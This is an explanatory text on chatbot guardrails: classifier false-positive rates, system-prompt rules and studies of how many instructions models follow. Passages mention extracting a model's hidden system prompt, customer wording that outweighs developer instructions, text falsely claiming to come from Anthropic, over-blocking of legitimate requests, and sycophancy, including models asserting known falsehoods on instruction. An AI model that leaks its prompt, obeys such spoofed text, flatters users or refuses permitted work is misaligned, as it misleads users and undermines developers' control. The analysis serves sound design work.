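The paper defines the 0.05% figure as the share of all queries that the classifier flagged in a one-month shadow deployment, when it ran alongside the live service without its verdicts taking effect. Anthropic calls this a refusal rate on harmless queries and an 87% drop from 0.38%, but the figure does not separate correct flags from false positives. When the researchers reran the older design for comparison, it flagged 0.073% of queries. Most of the drop from 0.38% therefore cannot be due to the new architecture and may instead reflect different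 thresholds, training data or traffic.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a very accurate classifier can block more acceptable messages than prohibited ones when prohibited messages are rare. Suppose a service receives 100 million messages, of which 1 in 10,000 is prohibited, and its classifier blocks 99% of prohibited messages and 0.1% of acceptable ones. It would block 9,900 prohibited messages and about 100,000 acceptable ones, so about 91% of the messages it blocked would be acceptable.

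| | Prohibited | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,900 | 99,990 |
| Let through | 100 | 99,890,010 |

Of the 109,890 blocked messages, 9,900 were prohibited, so about 9% of the blocks were correct. Catching all 10,000 prohibited messages would raise that share to only 9.1%. For half the blocks to be correct at a 99% detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a tenth of the original.

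The same reasoning limits what share of the blocks made by Anthropic's system can be correct. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the system would block 50,000 of every 100 million messages. If 1 message in 10,000 were prohibited there as well, at most 10,000 of those blocks, or 20%, could be correct. The true rate of prohibited requests may be quite different.

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another classifier examines the 109,890 blocked messages, again detects 99% of the prohibited ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it confirms 9,801 correct blocks and about 1,000 wrong ones. About 91% of the final blocks are then correct. In practice, two classifiers often misjudge the same texts, such as a student's question about a poison in a detective novel. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less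 correlated than those of two external classifiers, which they think explains why combining the probe with the external classifier worked so well.

The airline can more easily raise the share of blocks that are correct by running the classifier on fewer messages. In the earlier made-up case, 50 of the replies to 10,000 late refund requests contain a promise. The classifier from the table would catch about 50 promises and wrongly block about 10 other replies, so roughly five blocks in six would be correct. Ordinary code can limit the classifier to such requests by running it only when the logged-in customer has a partly flown ticket.

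### What happens after a block

How much a false positive matters depends on what the software does next. The airline can replace a blocked reply with its standard paragraph on refunds, which barely inconveniences a customer whose reply was blocked by mistake, so it can set a low threshold for blocking. False positives were more disruptive with ChatGPT's name filter because it ended the conversation.

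Testers of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, found problems that the team did not believe it could solve by rewording the prompt, according to the public decision record *Output guardrails* (2024). The team considered a separate model call for each rule, a single call covering all the rules, and a specially trained model. Separate calls would have shown more clearly which rule an answer had broken, but they cost more and took longer. Their false positives could also have added up, since ten checks that each wrongly block 0.1% of answers may together block up to 1%.

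With its pilot deadline approaching, the team chose a single call to GPT-4o after each answer and one general error message. Testing had shown good accuracy, though the record includes no figures. The team acknowledged that it would have no evidence-based comparison with a trained model. It singled out false positives as something to watch once the service was live. It was also concerned about missed violations but considered them acceptable in a closed pilot. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a team building such a check today would face much the same choices.

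Anthropic explained in August 2026 that when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, released that year, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, instead of being refused. This reduces the harm from a false positive but doesn't eliminate it. The checks for Opus 5 and its successor also cover files and search results, so Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger them. When Anthropic strengthened one of Fable 5's classifiers, it said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

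At first, some of Fable 5's checks gave users no sign that they had fired. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that it could target invisible checks more narrowly and release them sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic then called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the checks visible. Users can hardly report a mistake they cannot see, and the public found out about the David Mayer block only because ChatGPT displayed an error.

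### When the text does not contain the answer

Even a system that understood text perfectly would make some mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether an output is safe depends largely on where and how people use it. For example, a phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary email asking someone to open a link. The harm is on the linked page, which the model never receives. To rule out phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

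The argument is about models, but it applies equally to a classifier that reads only the conversation. "Your refund is on its way" is true for a customer whose flight the airline cancelled and false for one who has already taken the flight. A classifier that receives only this sentence must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content is harmful however it is used. Their examples are sexual images of children, which they consider it important to train models to refuse, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Software can compare a reply with a protected book without any information about the user. They originally listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew the example because the request does not show whether the person consented. Many developers refuse all intimate images anyway, which is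 reasonable because it inconveniences users much less than refusing to write any email would.

Hood's case is harder to classify. The text itself was harmful, since a reader could think worse of him without misusing it. But nobody could recognise the harm from the text alone, because the evidence that the text was false was in court records.

Dangerous knowledge is the most contested case. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain not to help bioterrorists. Anthropic's measurements are some evidence against this, because its classifier made answers to the eight test questions very hard to obtain while flagging only 0.05% of traffic. Many dangerous requests must therefore be recognisable from the conversation. But "very hard" is a lower standard than "certain", and with the more capable Fable 5 the company accepted a greater loss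 of legitimate biology work. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues in reply that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor do not really deny this, since they say training models to refuse is still useful.

The airline is in a better position than the author of a phishing filter, because it holds the missing information. It can give the classifier the narrower task of recognising any promise of a refund, true or false, and leave the rest to code:

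`if promises_refund(reply) and not refund_due(booking): block(reply)`

The learned part, `promises_refund`, will still sometimes miss a promise or flag one where there is none. The booking record determines whether the customer is owed any money.

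## Writing special-case instructions into the system prompt

The first correction a developer tries is usually to add a sentence to the system prompt. This can make bad replies rarer, whereas a check on the chatbot's replies can act only after the model has written a bad one. The model processes the prompt before every reply, so the new sentence takes effect as soon as the developer adds it, without any training. Deleting the sentence undoes the change.

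This speed matters most when the alternative is a new model. In spring 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. Willison recorded that OpenAI changed the system prompt as a temporary fix while it replaced the model. The Codex ban on creatures served the same purpose. A prompt can also supply facts more recent than the model's training data. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in Claude Opus 5's prompt about Anthropic's suspension of access to two other models in June 2026. The suspension came after Opus 5's training data ended, so the notice includes an instruction to confirm the event if a user brings it up.

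### Why the prompt usually outranks the user

The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers between them. The model has to learn to favour the system prompt, because the markers alone don't make it do so. In post-training, it sees conversations in which the two conflict. For example, the system prompt might limit a chatbot to cooking while the user asks for tax advice. Training rewards replies that follow the system prompt. It also needs examples of ordinary requests, such as one for metric units, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore users. With enough examples, the model tends to favour the system prompt even in conflicts it wasn't trained on.

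With an access control, the customer's wording has no effect. When a customer tries to open someone else's booking, the software compares the account number with the record and refuses. A language model processes the developer's instruction and the customer's message together, and training only makes it give more weight to the developer's. A customer's message can still outweigh the instruction, even if the customer means no harm, for instance by saying, "Your colleague on the phone already approved this, I just need it in writing."

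Anthropic tries to address this weakness in its system prompt for Claude Fable 5. The prompt appears in English in *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian version of an Anthropic documentation page. Anthropic sometimes adds reminders to the end of a user's message, so the model can't assume that the user wrote everything there. But users can also add text that "could even claim to be from Anthropic", and Anthropic instructs Claude to be cautious about it. An access control would establish who wrote the text before acting on it, but Claude has to judge that from the text itself, guided by a prompt that is also text.

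Models also differ in how closely they follow the system prompt, and following it more closely isn't always better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompt instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

### Three rules from Claude's prompts

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps, including earlier versions. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the collection is incomplete. It omits the prompts for the company's coding and office products, and the sections that the apps add for particular features. Outsiders fill some of these gaps by getting a model to write out its own prompt.

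Drew Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, uses an extracted copy of this kind to compare two versions. A model could make mistakes when it reproduces a long text, but Breunig's quotations match Anthropic's published wording exactly in two places where both are available: a rule about bullet points in Fable 5 and a rule about the word "genuinely" in Fable 5.1. These matches give some reassurance that the passages found only in the extracted copy are also accurate.

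In May 2025, Ásgeir Thor Johnson extracted the system prompt for Claude 3.7. Breunig quotes a rule from that copy about counting words, letters or characters. When asked to do this, Claude had to number each item and finish counting before answering.

The counting rule addresses a weakness caused by tokenization. A model may receive "strawberry" as two or three fragments, so the individual letters are not separate items in its input. If it writes the word out as s1, t2, r3, a4, w5, b6, e7, r8, r9, y10, the letters and their positions become part of the text from which it predicts the answer, and it can find an R at positions 3, 8 and 9. Because the rule prescribes a procedure rather than an answer, it works for words its writer never considered. But it applies only when a user asks Claude to count, and Claude also needs to count for other requests, such as writing a sentence of exactly twelve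 words.

**Opening with flattery.** A rule in Claude 4's prompt told the model never to begin by calling a question, idea or observation "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent, or any other positive adjective". The wording is from Breunig, who was probably also using an extracted copy, since the prompt he describes is about 23,000 tokens long and much of it is about tools. He thinks Anthropic added the rule in response to the trouble with GPT-4o, which happened about a month earlier, too late to address through new training. The timing fits, but he is inferring Anthropic's reason.

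This rule is easy to check because it names a position in the reply and a kind of word. It would stop "Great question!" but allow the same compliment in the second sentence. It also does nothing to stop a worse form of flattery, agreeing with a user who is wrong. Taken literally, it gets in the way of some honest answers. If someone asks whether it is a good idea to back up their files before an update, the natural reply begins by saying that it is a good idea.

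The third rule defines financial details as a kind of sensitive information. It appears in the extracted copies of the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts but not in Anthropic's published Fable 5 prompt. The rule seems to govern what Claude may remember about a user between conversations, since the newer version describes some facts as "storable".

The definition grew from 14 words to 62. Fable 5's version was a plain list that included income, balances and debts. The newer version adds that income includes invoices for a person's own work, and that balances include money already saved towards a goal. It excludes recurring payments such as rent and loan instalments, along with budgets, bills, savings goals and the name of the user's bank.

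If a user has saved $4,000 of a $10,000 goal for a car, Claude may store the goal but not the amount saved. If the user also pays $300 a month on a loan with 20 payments left, Claude may store the payment but not the $6,000 debt, even though anyone who knows the payment and the number remaining can calculate the debt. Each exception settles a case that the short list left open, but creates a new boundary that someone may have to clarify later. Breunig takes the growth as a sign that such requests had caused enough mistakes to justify a rewrite.

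### Choices in drafting a rule

A developer can state a ban with or without the reason for it. Fable 5.1's prompt lists "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" as words for Claude to avoid, and gives the reason that they "come off as disingenuous". With only the list, a model might switch to "to be perfectly frank". The reason gives it some basis for avoiding that phrase too, but the developer has to test whether the model does so.

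A rule can also set a number or leave the decision to the model. Fable 5's web search instructions suggested one tool call for a single fact, three to five for medium tasks and five to ten for deeper research. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced these numbers with "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig suspects that the model had been following the suggested numbers too literally. A number is easier to test, because software can count the calls. To test the new instruction, someone must first decide how many calls a good answer needed.

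Anthropic seems to be moving towards relying on its models' judgement more generally. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar, a member of the company's technical staff, says that its newest models work better with smaller prompts and that examples "tend to constrain" them. Willison's test of the Fable 5.1 prompt illustrates the effect of an example. In the prompt, Claude declines to draw Sonic the Hedgehog on a birthday banner and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the same request, Claude offered him the same axolotl in almost the same words. A close match is unsurprising for an identical request, and the test doesn't show whether Claude also offers axolotls in response to other requests.

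The financial definition became more detailed in the same release that removed the numbers from the search rule, perhaps because mistakes about financial data are more serious. An unnecessary search wastes a few seconds, but storing someone's debts breaches their privacy, so a developer will want more control over the borderline cases.

It also matters how broadly an instruction applies. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5 told Claude to write reports, documents and explanations in prose that "should never include bullets" unless the user asked for a list. Breunig considers Fable 5 a terrible writer that produces "short, curt points compressed into dense paragraphs", and he partly blames this rule. He thinks the model still composed lists and only removed the bullets. The Fable 5.1 prompt allows bullets where they make the text clearer and forbids formatting only in narrower cases, such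 as friendly or emotional chats.

His explanation is plausible, because a ban on bullets changes the layout of an answer without teaching the model to connect its points. But he reports no test of it, and the dense style could also come from training. A developer could test which explanation is right by giving the same model the same questions with and without the bullet rule and asking readers to judge the prose.

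### Measuring the effect of a prompt rule

Chatbots sometimes confirm a user's delusions, such as a belief that strangers are sending them coded messages. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5 tells Claude to avoid reinforcing such beliefs if it notices signs that a user is losing touch with reality.

A developer who tests such a rule needs the absolute rates as well as the relative reduction. An instruction that cut confirmations by three quarters could have lowered the rate from 40% of replies to 10%, or from 4% to 1%. The developer also needs to measure separately how often the same instruction makes a chatbot doubt someone whose neighbour really is following them.

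*Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives a reason to word such rules carefully. The study scored how well a model's replies intervened to protect the user. After the model had accepted the user's premises without challenge for four or more replies in a row, the average score was 0.60 in conversations with distressed users but only 0.24 in those with deluded users.

These correlations don't prove that accepting the premises caused the difference. But they suggest that a general instruction to accept what users say could be harmless for someone grieving and harmful for someone who believes a stranger is controlling their thoughts. Fable 5's published prompt makes a similar distinction by allowing Claude to validate a person's emotions "without validating false beliefs".

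A prompt rule can also reduce one error and cause another. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested models on factual questions that came with a user's incorrect belief, then added an instruction against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In several settings, the instruction reduced shifts from correct to incorrect answers, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with the instruction, some models also gave uncertain answers to questions they had answered correctly despite the user's belief. Without step-by-step reasoning, the rate of shifts from correct to uncertain was 21.8% for DeepSeek and 20.9% for Doubao. The rate was much lower for Qwen, and reasoning reduced it for all three.

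The two results have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net effect. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. An uncertain answer about a medicine is much safer than a wrong one, but a customer who asks whether a bag fits in the cabin needs a definite answer.

### The rules behind WhatsApp's support chatbot

Customers normally cannot see prompt rules, but in October 2026 a large set became public by accident. Redact, an American company that sells tools for removing web content, examined 545 WhatsApp support pages. It found 102 blocks of chatbot instructions in the code of 80 of them, according to TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste*. The instructions did not appear on screen, but anyone could read them in the pages' source code. РБК-Украина's *Скандальный слив кода* reports that journalists confirmed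 the text in archived copies from 9 October and that it was gone by 18 October.

The instructions on the page about deleting an account barred the chatbot from recommending that users contact any data-protection authority. Another block, for users who mentioned lawyers or legal action, barred it from citing privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, even if the user had brought them up. WhatsApp's spokesman, Joshua Breckman, blamed a technical error for the exposure and said the company wanted its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice (Infobae, *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp*, 2026).

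That reason justifies a ban on legal opinions, because a chatbot could easily misstate the law, but it doesn't justify hiding that a regulator exists. TecnoAndroid points out that WhatsApp's European privacy notice tells users they can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another authority. A chatbot could repeat this without interpreting any law. A rule that matched the stated reason would forbid opinions on whether WhatsApp had broken the law and have the chatbot point users to the privacy notice if they want to complain.

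Many of the other instructions were ordinary or even protective. One barred the chatbot from suggesting that a minor give a false age. Another required it to explain that it could not handle refunds for WhatsApp Plus, a paid subscription, and to direct the customer to the app store that took the payment. Redact found the instructions but no records of conversations, so its discovery doesn't show how often the chatbot followed them.

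### Drafting the airline's rule

In the first version of the rule, the airline told the chatbot not to promise, offer or imply a refund if the customer had already flown any part of the ticket.

Suppose a passenger flies to Lisbon and the airline then cancels her flight home. The airline owes her money for the cancelled flight, but the rule is so broad that it forbids the chatbot even to imply this.

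Another passenger writes, "I won't be on Friday's flight home. How soon will I get the money?" He has flown the outbound leg but doesn't mention it. Unless the model has looked up his booking, it lacks the fact that triggers the rule and may promise him a refund.

A revised version could read:

> Before you write anything about whether a customer will get money back, call `refund_due` for the booking. If it returns true, confirm that a refund is due. If it returns false, explain that the ticket is not refundable and link to the refund terms. If the call fails, write that you cannot confirm a refund and link to the refund form. Do not rely on the customer's description of the trip. Customers make plans based on your answer, and the airline may have to honour it.

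The trigger is now the topic of the reply, which the model can recognise without knowing about the trip. The exception for cancelled flights has moved into the code of `refund_due`, so the prompt doesn't need a growing list of exceptions like the one for financial details. Like the WhatsApp Plus rule, the new version also gives the chatbot something useful to tell a customer who can't have a refund.

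The instruction still applies too broadly in one harmless case. If someone who hasn't bought a ticket asks whether the airline gives refunds at all, the lookup fails because there is no booking, and the chatbot replies that it cannot confirm a refund instead of explaining the policy. The airline could add a sentence to the prompt to cover general questions.

A more serious weakness is that the model may skip the call, because the instruction to make it is only text. The airline's software can avoid this by calling `refund_due` itself and adding the result to the conversation before the model replies. Anthropic offers a trial feature for Fable 5.1 called turn-scoped system messages, which applies an instruction to a single turn. With it, the software could insert "No refund is due on this booking. Do not promise one." when the passenger asks about Friday's flight. The model no longer has to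 decide whether to check or work out which exception applies. But if the passenger has two bookings, the software must first find out which one he means.

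## What happens when many instructions apply at once

Over a year, the airline adds to its refund rule others about baggage, pets, seat changes, tone and competitors' names, until its system prompt holds 80 rules. Each rule passed a test when the airline added it, but the model could now break any of the 80 in a single reply.

If the model follows each rule with probability p, and the failures are independent, it follows all n rules with probability

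P(all n rules followed) = pⁿ.

| How often the model follows each rule | All of 10 rules | All of 40 rules | All of 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 1.7% |

For 95% of replies to follow all 80 rules, the model would have to follow each rule about 99.94% of the time, which means breaking it once in roughly 1,560 replies. At 95% per rule, few replies are perfect, but the average reply still follows 76 of the 80. The four broken rules matter more if they concern refunds than if they concern exclamation marks.

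Rules can also conflict. Eighty rules form 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs, and an 81st rule would add another 80.

The formula relies on two assumptions that may not hold: that a rule is as easy to follow in a long list as it is alone, and that every rule applies to every reply.

### How rules affect one another

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models write short Python programs under as many as six style rules, such as adding a licence notice, indenting with spaces and keeping every line below a maximum length. When the line limit was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With the other five rules added, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but they show how far a rule's success rate can fall. One plausible cause is the licence notice, because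 a model that writes each legal paragraph as a single long line will break the limit every time.

The same researchers tried two ways of predicting how often a model would follow every rule in a writing task. First they multiplied the success rates that each rule had on its own. With ten rules, the predictions were wrong by 34 percentage points on average. When they used success rates from prompts that contained ten rules, the error fell to 2 points. Multiplication therefore works well if the rates come from prompts of the right length:

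P(all n rules followed) ≈ p₁(n) × p₂(n) × … × pₙ(n),

where pᵢ(n) is how often the model follows rule i when the prompt contains n rules. If the airline tests its refund rule alone, it measures pᵢ(1), which may be far too optimistic.

Newer models show the same pattern. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, between one and twelve rules that code could check, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. On average, the models followed a single rule about 72% of the time. Each additional rule multiplied the average by about 0.92, bringing it to about 41% with eight rules. Failures were nearly independent, with a mean correlation of 0.067 between pairs of rules. The most correlated pairs depended on the same feature of the answer. For example, a model that writes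 the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to the sentence count.

The models followed all eight rules in 5.7% of answers. If every model followed each rule independently 41% of the time, the figure would be 0.41⁸, or 0.08%. Most of this gap probably comes from averaging over very different models. Suppose one model follows each rule 72% of the time and another 10%. Their average is also 41%, but the first follows all eight rules about 7% of the time, so the average for the two is about 3.6%. Developers therefore need figures for the particular model they use.

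Vasileva's rules were much harder than most of the airline's would be, so the thresholds don't apply to the airline. Even GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, gave perfect answers less than half the time when given seven rules. With eight or more rules, a ban on a single word kept 89% of its original success rate. Success rates fell fastest for rules that the model has to track through the whole answer, such as a word-count range.

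Counting the best of five attempts raised the share of perfect answers by at most 22 to 24 points, less than half the gain expected if the attempts had been independent. The models tended to fail the same prompts again. Telling the models to plan the answer first made no consistent difference.

### How many rules current models can follow

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, tested much longer lists. Five models wrote short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Each of the others required or banned a particular word. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats (Markdown, plain text, prose and a table) and placed them in either the system prompt or the user's message. At each number of rules, every model wrote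 20 essays for each combination of format and placement, 160 in all. Code then checked whether each essay followed every rule.

| Model | Perfect essays, 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
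| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 80 rules, almost no essays were perfect in any format. Gemini wrote three perfect essays out of 160 (1.9%), and Qwen wrote one (0.6%). No model wrote a perfect essay with 120 rules or more, though zero in 160 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

Claude Sonnet 5's score with ten rules corresponds to following each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its essays with 40 rules would have followed every rule, but only 23.8% did, which corresponds to about 96.5% per rule.

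The small risks of breaking each rule, added together, probably don't fully explain the collapse at 80 rules. Eliav found the same floor when counting only the five rules that were always present. If almost no essay satisfies even those five, at least one of them must have become very hard to follow. The word-count range is a likely candidate, because a short essay has little room for dozens of required words. A developer whose long prompt starts to fail should therefore check whether one rule accounts for most of the failures before cutting the whole list.

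Layout made less difference than the number of rules. Most models did about equally well in all four formats, but Gemini Flash was the main exception. With 80 rules, it followed 10.7 percentage points fewer of them when they were in prose than in plain text, and 15 points fewer when they were in a table. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's check of the rules.

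When 160 rules were moved from the system prompt to the user's message, the share that Claude Haiku followed rose by 6.6 percentage points, and the share that Gemini Flash followed fell by 8.7. The move made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A layout that works well with one model may therefore need to be tested again on its successor.

An older test, IFScale, had between 10 and 500 rules, each a word that the model had to include in a business report (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*). With 500 rules, the best of 20 models followed 68%. IFScale measures the share of rules followed, while Eliav's test requires all of them, so this result is much closer to Eliav's zeros than it seems. A report with 68% of the 500 words lacks 160 of them and would fail Eliav's test.

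According to the summary of IFScale results in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), models given long lists of required words mostly failed by leaving words out. They were also more likely to miss words in the last third of the list than in the first. This difference was greatest in lists of 150 to 200 words, while in the longest lists errors were spread evenly.

The 68% is now out of date. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported that current models could include all 500 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of them at 5,000. Arize sells AI monitoring tools, and its blog post describes an informal test without peer review. Arize acknowledges that including named words is only a proxy for following instructions in general.

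That limitation helps explain why current models can include 500 required words in Arize's test but can't follow 80 rules in Eliav's. A report with no length limit can grow until every word fits. Eliav's essays had a word limit and banned some words while requiring others, so following one rule could make another harder to follow. The number of rules is a poor measure of a prompt's difficulty unless the rules are of the same kind.

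Kutomanov proposes a more uniform unit, a rule that replaces one word with another. A model receives a meaningless text and a list of these rules, which are equally simple and independent of each other, and code can check every replacement. In a trial with 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 at the highest density of words to replace. Kutomanov is an independent researcher, and the paper gives no sign of peer review. GPT-4o mini is an old model and the task is artificial, so these figures matter less than the method, which could put different models on one scale. The lower capacity at high density also suggests that performance depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are.

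### When most of the rules do not apply

Eliav's essays and IFScale's reports had to satisfy every rule at once, whereas the airline's chatbot only has to follow the rules relevant to each question. When a customer asks about a suitcase, the baggage rule and a few general rules about tone apply, but the rules about pets and refunds don't. A test that applies the whole list at once therefore greatly overstates how hard it is to follow most per-case rules.

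It does not follow that the other rules are harmless. The model still has to recognise that they don't apply. Suppose that a of the n rules apply to a message, that the model misses each of these with probability m, and that it wrongly applies each of the others with probability w. If the errors are independent,

P(no mistake) = (1 − m)ᵃ × (1 − w)ⁿ⁻ᵃ.

If two of 80 rules apply, m is 5% and w is 0.1%, the model makes no mistake in 83% of replies. If all 80 rules applied, the figure would be 1.7%, so the objection is strong. But if w rises to 1%, the 83% falls to 41% because of mistakes involving rules that don't apply.

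In *Test, then Route* (2026), a model given a single conditional rule first judged whether the condition held and then, later in its calculation, chose the action. Either stage can go wrong. When the model only had to choose between fixed answers, it was right 98% of the time on one realistic rule and 96% on another. Both figures are well below the 99.94% that each of 80 rules would require if all of them applied.

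Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on professional duties, some of which have recognised exceptions. A doctor, for example, must normally be open with a patient but may withhold information if disclosing it would cause serious harm. A model can fail by following the normal duty when an exception applies, or by invoking an exception when its conditions have not been met. Across all scenarios, the models averaged 95.9% for recommending the appropriate action, with half credit for hedged answers.

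The error rate of about 4% probably doesn't hold for all of the airline's inactive rules, though it would be disastrous if it did. Some of the scenarios were deliberately close to the boundary of the exception, whereas a question about a suitcase is nowhere near the rule about refunds. Suppose that two rules apply, five others nearly apply, and the model always ignores the remaining 73. If it handled each of the first seven correctly 95.9% of the time, it would make no mistake in 0.959⁷ ≈ 75% of replies. On this estimate, the five similar rules considerably raise the chance of a mistake, and the 73 unrelated ones don't affect it.

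The estimate is rough. Only about two dozen of the 107 scenarios in *ContextAdapt* test exceptions, so the 95.9% mostly reflects normal duties. The scenarios also test norms that models may know from training, rather than a list of rules in a prompt. Three language models judged the answers, and the paper had not yet been accepted for publication.

Real prompts mix rules that always apply with rules that apply only sometimes. *AgentIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on instructions from 50 real applications. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 rules, some of them conditional. According to Kutomanov, even the best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions in full. If all the rules were equally hard and the failures independent, that model would have followed each rule at most about 90% of the time. The models tested are at least a year old, and newer ones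 may do better. The result is still a reason not to assume that conditional rules make a prompt easy, though it doesn't show how a model would handle 80 rules of which two apply.

The airline's hardest cases are probably those in which several rules about the same subject apply at once. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that refunds items within seven days, does not refund opened items, and does refund defective ones. If a customer returns an opened, defective item on day three, the model has to recognise that the rule about defects is an exception to the rule about opened items. If the customer returns it on day nine, the rules do not settle whether the defect also overrides the time limit.

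Yu and colleagues built 96 cases that each required five if-then rules, including exceptions, conflicts and rules that took priority over others. The best of 11 models earned about 54% of the available points when the five rules came from the same source and 50% when they came from different ones. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't pass rates. Models missed relevant rules, misapplied some they found, and failed to track how one rule affected another. The researchers used a language model to generate the cases and deliberately made the rules more complicated than a sensible airline would.

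The objection therefore holds well for rules on unrelated subjects but much less well for rules on the same subject. The airline can probably add a rule about pets without much effect on how the model handles refunds. Adding a fifth refund rule to the four on used tickets, cancelled flights, airport taxes and vouchers is more likely to cause mistakes.

### Omitted, misapplied and contradictory rules

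When a chatbot with a long prompt gives a bad reply, the right correction depends on how the rules failed.

| Failure | Example from the airline | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits a rule | It explains that a ticket is not refundable but leaves out the link to the refund terms | Fewer rules in force at once, or code that adds the link |
| The model applies a rule in the wrong case | It refuses a refund to a customer whose return flight the airline cancelled | A clearer condition, or software that selects the rules |
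| Two rules contradict each other | One limits replies to 40 words and another requires a 90-word notice | A rewrite, or a statement of which rule comes first |

**Measuring omissions** requires care when most rules are conditional. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test for coding agents, scores every rule as passed, failed or not applicable. Without the "not applicable" category, the airline's test might count the rule about pets as followed in every conversation about refunds. A model that broke the only two rules that applied would then still score 78 out of 80, or 97.5%.

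To reduce omissions, software can select the relevant rules for each message and leave the others out of the prompt. But if the software selects by similarity, the model may misapply rules as a result. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a moderation system that retrieved earlier cases resembling the text under review. One text described someone who was exhausted and cried at a desk without anyone noticing. The model correctly treated this as ordinary sadness without the retrieved cases, but classed it as a more serious mental-health risk when given them, because they also mentioned loneliness and feeling invisible.

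*Beyond Similarity* (2026) selects rules by their conditions instead. For each rule, a language model is given the message and the condition but not the action, so it cannot choose a rule because the action looks useful. If the condition is unclear, the model has to answer no. As a result, fewer rules are misapplied but more are left out, which would be the wrong trade-off for the airline's refund rule. A customer who writes "I won't need Friday's flight, what happens now?" may or may not be asking for money. Including the rule unnecessarily does little harm, but leaving it out could lead to a false promise. The airline could have the model answer yes in doubtful cases for that rule and no for most others.

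Selecting only the rules that apply to a case does not resolve contradictions among them. If each of the airline's 3,160 pairs of rules has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of conflicting, the airline should expect about three conflicts, and the chance of having none is about 4%.

Vasileva's test shows how quickly conflicts accumulate when rules constrain the same text. The program that assembled the prompts rejected about 32% of random combinations of four rules as incompatible, and about 98% of combinations of twelve. A conflict rate of roughly 6% per pair would explain both figures, because four rules form 6 pairs and twelve form 66 (the share of combinations without a conflict would be 0.938⁶ ≈ 68% for four rules and 0.938⁶⁶ ≈ 1.5% for twelve). The finding that failures are nearly independent applies only to the combinations that passed this check. The airline's rules cover many subjects,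 so they should conflict much less often.

Vasileva also gave the models 444 prompts that no answer could satisfy. One required the word "telephone" and banned the letter "e". On prompts like this, the models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When a ban on digits conflicted with a requirement for numbers with a given sum, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. These preferences held across all 15 models. They are unrelated to what a developer considers important, so if the refund rule matters more than the word limit, the developer should say so in the prompt.

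Other rules don't contradict each other but are hard to follow together, such as a 60-word limit and an instruction to explain every option the customer has. A developer can look for such pairs by checking whether the model follows one rule less often when the prompt also contains the other.

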